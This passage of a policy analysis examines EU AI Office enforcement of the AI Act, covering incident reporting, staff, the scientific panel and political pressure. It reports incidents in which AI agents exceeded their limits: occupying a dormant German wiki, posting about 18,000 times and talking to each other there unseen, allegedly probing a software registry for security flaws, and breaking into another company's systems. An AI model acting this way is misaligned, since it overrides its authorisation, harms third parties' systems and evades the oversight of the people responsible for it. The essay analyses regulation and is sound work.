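OpenAI has a better defence on the facts. It said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would then have to show what Sol contributed to the attack, or argue that the Act also covers the unreleased model.

The Commission would also find it difficult to fine OpenAI for what happened in July, because it gained the power to impose fines only in August. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and a court could extend that rule to these fines.

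The Commission could avoid most of these problems by focusing on what the companies did afterwards. When a company sees its model break into another company's systems, it learns about the risk posed by every similar model it sells, and Article 55 clearly requires it to take that into account. If OpenAI had left a known weakness in a released model after 2 August, the Commission could pursue that failure without deciding whether the July test was exempt.

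### Incidents that outsiders discovered

OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face suggests that the duty to report serious incidents can work. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Two cases that came to light in September support that concern.

In the first incident, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts and communicated with each other through the site. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what had happened, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. In the second, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm allegations that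 they had looked for exploitable security flaws.

A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the incident. Both cite the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the spokesman meant.

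Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, and the wording allows that. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm done, and nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki caused any measurable damage. But a regulator that wants to prevent a loss of control needs to hear about unintended model behavior before it causes serious harm. The Commission could issue guidance on which incidents of this kind a company must report.

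Detection is a separate problem. Outside researchers exposed both incidents, and if a company misses an incident, the AI Office can ask about it only if someone else reports it. In mid-September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster. The Commission said it was discussing planned changes to control techniques with OpenAI and other leading developers.

### Staff and money

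The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom more than 40 work in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (June 2026) reports that Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise helps in assessing whether a model could be stolen or escape, but it is less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological virus.

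Forty people can read every Model Report from a handful of providers, but testing the models takes far more work. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the unit works on evaluations and a thorough evaluation takes ten people three months. The Office could then complete eight a year if no incidents interrupted the work. If five providers each released two major models a year, it would have ten to test. A team of this size will have to choose carefully which models to test.

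According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its staff also have to read the answers from the 30 or more companies that received questions about copyright and training data.

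The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its technical team was considerably larger than the AI Office's safety unit, even though the institute does not have to write guidance, handle complaints or prepare cases for court. The institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot order a company to change a model. The AI Office has stronger legal powers but fewer people to produce the evidence it needs to use them.

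The think tank Pour Demain estimates that the Office will need at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. That is about four times the current size of the safety unit, though some of the Office's other staff also do supervisory work. Even with enough funding, the Office is likely to have difficulty recruiting, because AI companies want the same specialists and can pay them much more.

The Commission can buy some of the expertise from outside contractors. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a separate contract for evaluating AI agents. The 2025 tender was worth about €9 million in total, which could pay for useful tests but is small compared with the British institute's annual budget.

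It is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment. Without them, its tests could repeat the accidents it is investigating. Before August, the Commission had to negotiate for access. In July it was still discussing with Anthropic how to test the company's Mythos model without endangering essential infrastructure in the EU or letting Anthropic obtain sensitive information. Anthropic had already given access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission can now demand access to a model, but it still needs a safe place to run the model and people who know how to test it.

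### The scientific panel and outside evaluators

The scientific panel adds expertise that the Office would struggle to hire. In June 2026, the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and panel member, as its lead scientific adviser.

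In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, worried that national quotas would weaken the panel. He said member states had insisted on at least one expert each and on reserving 80% of the seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. He doubted that every small country had someone with enough experience of the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to choose people who had tested such models independently.

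The final membership partly addresses his concern. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one national of every member state, and 50 of the 60 members come from the countries covered by the 80% rule. But the panel also includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The quotas may have kept out some stronger candidates, but the panel still has relevant experience.

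A bigger limitation is the panel members' time. Most work at universities, and others for public bodies, research organisations or civil-society groups. They can give the Office a second opinion but cannot replace full-time staff who run tests and read logs. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission has not announced any formal alert from the panel about the summer's incidents.

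Outside evaluators could do more of the practical work, but the people who know these models best have often had contracts with the companies that make them. The Commission must consider such contracts when it appoints experts for its own evaluations. If it is strict about them, it will have few experienced testers to choose from, but if it is lenient, a provider could easily argue in court that the experts were not independent. The Commission has held workshops with experts to develop independence and qualification requirements for the evaluators that providers use under the Code. Until those requirements exist, the Office will have to judge these evaluators case by case.

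### Dialogue or formal enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as a "first tool of choice". It says the Office would continue and perhaps intensify them after August, and may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. These dialogues are informal, unlike the structured dialogue in the Act, which can lead to binding commitments. The Commission has not announced a structured dialogue with any provider.

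The Office has good reasons to begin informally. Companies know more than the Office about their models, and their engineers may speak more openly before lawyers have to approve what they say. A company can also fix a weak safeguard within days of a conversation, whereas a formal case may take years. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before it could force them to, which is some evidence that they valued the relationship.

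Civil-society groups have urged the Commission in writing to use its powers early. The best argument for doing so is that informal talks leave no public record, so outsiders cannot hold a company or the Office to account if the company privately promises to improve its testing and then does little. A first formal decision would also show other providers what the Commission considers inadequate. If the Commission waits for a perfect case, companies may release several generations of models before they learn what Article 55 requires.

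The Commission's conduct so far fits its stated policy reasonably well. It began with dialogue, and reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after deciding that their voluntary documents were insufficient. Its pace is also not unusual. Under the Digital Services Act, it sent X a formal request about seven weeks after the main duties began to apply to the company, and opened proceedings less than four months after they began to apply. The AI Office sent its first requests in about three weeks, but had not announced proceedings after four months. The first fine under the Digital Services Act took more than two years, so the lack of an AI fine as of December 2026 is weak evidence of the Commission's intentions.

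The Office's explanation of whom it questioned is more worrying. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This saves work, but it makes sense only if those talks produce information as complete as a formal reply. Otherwise, a company might learn that frequent meetings are an easy way to avoid giving written answers for which it could be fined.

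### Pressure from Washington and industry

Most providers of the most advanced models are American, so an early fine under Article 55 would probably fall on an American company. The US government has repeatedly objected to European penalties on such companies. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened an investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department barred former Commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

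The American complaint is that the EU writes rules that mainly burden foreign companies and then collects large fines from them. Foreign companies do bear a disproportionate share of the cost, because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly foreign. Article 55 applies equally to a European company such as Mistral if its model meets the threshold.

Trade threats give the Commission a reason for caution, since retaliation would hurt European exporters. But they have not stopped it from fining American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, etailment reports. A first AI case may be more vulnerable to political pressure, because the law is untested and the evidence will often depend on a disputed forecast of harm. Officials would find a fine based on such a forecast harder to defend than one for a documented breach.

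In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations because they considered the rules unclear and overlapping. The EU later delayed the requirements for high-risk systems but kept Article 55 on schedule. The Commission shares part of the companies' concern and, in a text published by the Council of the EU, committed itself to a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act.

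Uncertainty about the law is a fair reason to explain the rules before punishing borderline mistakes, but not to ignore a company that refuses to answer questions or leaves a known flaw unrepaired, because neither case depends on a subtle reading of the law. Providers of the most advanced models also had a year to prepare before the Commission could fine them.

A stronger argument for restraint is that if every incident report led to a penalty, companies would have an incentive to look less carefully for incidents and to define them narrowly. The Commission can reduce that risk by imposing smaller fines on companies that report promptly and fully, and by reserving its harshest treatment for those that conceal what they know. This works only if companies believe the Office will eventually find out what they leave out. It was outside researchers who found out in the wiki and RubyGems cases.
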